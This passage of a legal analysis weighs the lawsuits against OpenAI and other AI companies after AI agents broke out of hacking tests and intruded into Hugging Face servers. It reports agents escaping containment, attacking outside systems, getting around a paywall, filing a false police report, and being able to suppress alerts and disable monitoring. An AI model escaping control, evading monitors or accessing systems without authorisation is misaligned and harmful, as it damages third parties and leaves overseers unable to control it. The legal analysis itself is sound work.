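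Such an order also has drawbacks. Judges are usually reluctant to supervise engineering, and rules written for the tests of 2026 could be out of date before an appeal is over. Very strict isolation might also make some useful safety tests impossible. A court could address some of these problems by appointing an outside expert to monitor compliance and letting either side ask for changes. LASST has not publicly proposed terms like these, although its request for any other proper relief leaves room for them. It would first have to show, with evidence from after July, that OpenAI's testing is still unsafe.

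## Other legal grounds for the same intrusion

SB 53, California's safety law for advanced AI, did not cover the July intrusion, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Any court case over the intrusion therefore has to rely on a more general law. LASST chose the CDAFA, though the federal anti-hacking law was another option. Two later lawsuits in the same San Francisco court focus on how AI companies build and test their models.

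### The federal anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Section 1030(g) also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for damages and an injunction, usually only if the loss is at least $5,000 in a year. Hugging Face's bill for outside forensic specialists alone would probably exceed that. The company has two years to sue, one year less than under the CDAFA.

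The main obstacle to a CFAA claim is the word "intentionally". The federal offence of obtaining information used "knowingly", as the CDAFA still does, until Congress changed the word in 1986. The Senate committee behind the change explained that the conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective". An OpenAI engineer who was certain that the agents would break into an outside server, but did not want them to, would have the knowledge California requires but arguably not the intent that federal law requires. OpenAI's description of the agents' actions as "unintended" is therefore a much better answer to a CFAA claim than to a CDAFA claim.

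The federal offence also has no equivalent of the CDAFA's words "causes to be accessed". A prosecutor could use a general federal provision against causing another to commit a crime, but it applies only to people who do so willfully.

Cohen and colleagues' recklessness theory faces the same obstacle, because it also requires intentional access. They also point to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs the US Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order affects which cases prosecutors pursue first, but it can't change what they have to prove. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a federal charge over the intrusion.

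Some senators seem to think existing law is inadequate. On 30 September, the day after LASST sued, a bipartisan group called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down why they reduced a model's safeguards, how they planned to contain the model and who approved the decision. This record can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. But if OpenAI kept one for its July tests, LASST will want to read it, because it might also show what the staff knew.

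The US Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who searched a licence plate database for money had not "exceeded" his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The holding does little to help OpenAI, because its agents were not entitled to use Hugging Face's production servers.

Another passage in *Van Buren* matters more to LASST. In it, the Supreme Court read "damage" and "loss" in the CFAA as focused on technological harm, such as corrupted files. Staff hours spent briefing regulators are very different from that. The federal law still looks more open to outsiders than the CDAFA in one respect, because "any person" can sue, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that this isn't limited to the computer's owner. However, the CFAA also bars civil suits over the negligent design of software,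 and OpenAI could argue that a complaint about badly built agents is such a suit.

LASST could have based its UCL claim on the CFAA, as it did with the CDAFA. It would have had to prove a more demanding state of mind, and relying on a federal statute might have given OpenAI grounds to try to move the case to federal court. It is hard to see what LASST would have gained.

### The attorney general's suit

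Rob Bonta's complaint of 16 November names the same two defendants as LASST's and brings one claim under the UCL and one for public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta's case depends much less than LASST's on what OpenAI knew about the break-in. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards. There is far more evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, which is the knowledge he alleges, than that it knew of the break-in. OpenAI deliberately switched off filters for its hacking tests, and the complaint says the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

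In California, a **public nuisance** is roughly something that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. Polluted water and blocked roads are traditional examples. A defendant can be liable for mere carelessness, and a court can order them to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous.

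OpenAI can object that its agents did not affect a considerable number of people, since they broke into one company and a handful of accounts. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, but that widespread risk is not quite the same as interference with everyone. Bonta's better reply is the complaint's point that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. They pay for protection now, whether or not an agent ever attacks them. LASST makes much the same argument in its "unfair" claim.

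LASST would have trouble bringing a nuisance claim itself. A private plaintiff can sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Hugging Face could easily show such an injury, but it is more doubtful that LASST's lost staff time would qualify.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when it was failing to follow its own internal policies. Under the UCL, the state needs to show only that members of the public were likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone relied on the statements.

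Since *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a private plaintiff who sues under the UCL over a misrepresentation has also had to show that they relied on it themselves. LASST would have to say that it believed OpenAI's safety assurances and lost money as a result. This would seem odd, because LASST had spent much of its short existence campaigning against OpenAI's plans.

According to Rijo, OpenAI has publicly reported only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but it admitted more than 80 to the attorney general's office. Rijo also notes that the state's press release refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", while its complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The complaint's wording is safer, because an agent can escape its test environment, and so be out of control, without hacking anyone.

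Bonta, suing for the state, seeks an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). LASST couldn't ask for those profits because it is a private plaintiff under the UCL.

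The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Deceptive statements can produce many more violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted violations by the communications the company sent out. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to the state's complaint, so the deception claim may have the most money at stake.

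The caption of the state's complaint cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. The state may also rely, as LASST does, on the CDAFA (the anti-hacking law) or section 1714.46 (the ban on blaming an AI's autonomy), because a caption needn't list every law that a UCL claim borrows. Smalley describes the suit as alleging unlawful as well as unfair practices, but the unlawful practice could be the nuisance itself. Neither Smalley nor Boone mentions the CDAFA or section 1714.46.

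OpenAI replied more fully to this suit than to LASST's. It complained that the state had singled it out, and said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing more incidents. These steps help OpenAI argue that a court doesn't need to order anything, but they are weak evidence of whether its earlier assurances were true, because they all came after the intrusion. In response to the charge that it obstructed the investigation, OpenAI said it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office.

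Other states have also acted, though not all over hacking. Alabama issued a subpoena over the intrusion, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa leads a coalition that has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June, before the intrusion, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

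### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI and four of its competitors are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer; Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow, which also represents LASST against OpenAI; and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs begins with Hugging Face. It then lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Some of these incidents involved Anthropic's models. The complaint also describes much larger dangers, mainly by quoting the defendants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really,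 really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The plaintiffs bring their claim under the UCL. Their opening pages say that AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm", but name no statute that the companies themselves broke. LASST cites the CDAFA for this purpose. As in LASST's case, the plaintiffs also have to connect the program's act to the company. The companies' own warnings that their products might kill everyone fit an "unfair" claim better, because the companies have at least admitted that the possible harm is large.

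The nonprofits also ask for far more than LASST does. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that they want to block further development of the most advanced models, and they write in their complaint that "Defendants must be stopped". The orders LASST wants would let OpenAI keep building models.

This difference matters if a court weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. The judge in LASST's case would only have to compare OpenAI's tests with better-isolated ones. In the nonprofits' case, the court would have to weigh the possible harm of advanced AI against everything useful that people might do with it, which few judges will want to do.

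### The routes compared

The table assumes that LASST's factual claims are true and leaves out defences. Each entry gives the usual rule rather than a prediction about this intrusion.

| Route | Who may use it | State of mind | Injury to the plaintiff | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAFA, borrowed through the UCL (LASST) | A private party who lost money or property; public prosecutors | Knowing | Required for a private party | Injunction, restitution; civil penalties only for prosecutors |
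| CDAFA directly | Owner or lessee of the computer or data | Knowing | Damage or loss | Damages, injunction, attorneys' fees |
| CFAA, civil claim | Anyone with damage or loss of the right kind | Intentional access | Usually a loss of at least $5,000 | Damages, injunction |
| CFAA, prosecution | Federal prosecutors | Intentional access; some offences add recklessness about damage | None, though some offences require damage to someone | Fines; prison for individuals |
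| UCL, unfair or deceptive practices (attorney general) | Public prosecutors; private parties under stricter rules | No guilty state of mind | None for prosecutors | Injunction, restitution, civil penalties |
| Public nuisance (attorney general) | Public officials; private parties with a special injury | Carelessness can be enough | None for officials, but the nuisance must affect many people | An order to end the nuisance or pay for ending it |
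| UCL, brought by the four nonprofits | A private party who lost money or property | Depends on the practice alleged | Required | Injunction, restitution |

The attorney general has the easiest route, because he doesn't need to have lost anything and has two claims that don't require OpenAI to have known about the break-in. A UCL claim also lets him use the CDAFA.

Hugging Face could also bring an ordinary negligence claim, which the table omits. This claim would fit the public evidence about OpenAI's staff better than either anti-hacking law. Its main difficulty would be a rule against recovering purely financial losses for negligence, which the California Supreme Court applied in 2019 to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face could respond that the agents had compromised its own machines, an argument LASST cannot make.

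The CDAFA is useful to LASST mainly because it forbids the break-in itself. A court applying it has to decide only whether OpenAI did what the statute prohibits, not how safe AI testing ought to be. But LASST has to prove knowledge, which the state can largely avoid doing.

### How the other cases could affect LASST's

A ruling by one San Francisco trial judge doesn't bind another, although judges read each other's decisions. The court could also assign related cases to the same judge. A published appellate decision in any of these cases would bind the trial court in LASST's suit.

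LASST could gain most from the state's investigation. Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office has more resources to fight over documents than a small nonprofit does. If it obtains and publishes messages from the staff who saw agents on the internet in May, those messages could give LASST the evidence of knowledge it lacks.

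The state's suit could also help LASST against the OpenAI Foundation. LASST may have to show that the Foundation took part in decisions about testing. Rijo quotes the state's allegation that the Foundation is responsible for "overseeing and reviewing" the company's safety and security processes. Formal responsibility for oversight doesn't prove that the Foundation took part in those decisions, but it is a reason to ask what the Foundation reviewed before the tests resumed on 7 July.

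The state's complaint also gives LASST some help in showing future risk. Boone reports that it cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. LASST needs evidence that the danger continued after July, and this disclosure comes closer to providing it than the incidents in May and June do, although an agent that can disable monitoring hasn't necessarily entered anyone else's computer. San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes an August statement in which OpenAI wrote that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". OpenAI would therefore find it harder to say that it didn't foresee another escape.

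A finding that the July attack was foreseeable would support LASST's argument that OpenAI "caused" the access, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI acted knowingly. If the state proved foreseeability at trial, LASST might persuade its own judge that OpenAI can't dispute it again. But a state victory on carelessness alone could also make LASST's harder claim look unnecessary.

The nonprofits' suit carries more risk for LASST. Its plaintiffs are private organisations that must show they lost money or property, so it may produce an early ruling on whether advocacy groups can sue AI companies under the UCL. A ruling in their favour would help LASST, but a loss would hurt it, especially if the court found that staff time spent responding to AI incidents was not enough to show such a loss. LASST could still point to the hours it spent on one particular break-in.

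The nonprofits also allege that "there is no reliable method to control" the defendants' AI systems. That helps LASST argue that OpenAI knew the danger, but it could make the order LASST wants harder to enforce. If charged with contempt, OpenAI could quote Whitmer's own filing to argue that nobody can guarantee what an agent will do. LASST could reply that a company that can't control its agents can still choose not to run them in a hacking test.

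California judges may also decline to hear a UCL claim that would require them to set complicated economic policy, and leave the matter to the legislature. A request to halt frontier AI at five companies is an obvious candidate. OpenAI would then ask LASST's judge to decline too. LASST would answer that the legislature has already addressed hacking in the CDAFA, but that argument would be much weaker for its separate claim that the testing was unfair.

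OpenAI might settle with the state before LASST gets to trial. If OpenAI agreed to isolate its tests and report escapes, a judge could decide that LASST no longer needed an injunction. The settlement might also bar LASST's claim. In *Citizens for Open Access to Sand and Tide v. Seadrift Association* (1998), an appeals court held that a private group could not reopen a dispute over public access to a beach because public agencies had already settled it on the public's behalf. LASST would argue that it is suing over its own lost staff time, but the orders it seeks would mostly protect other people's computers.
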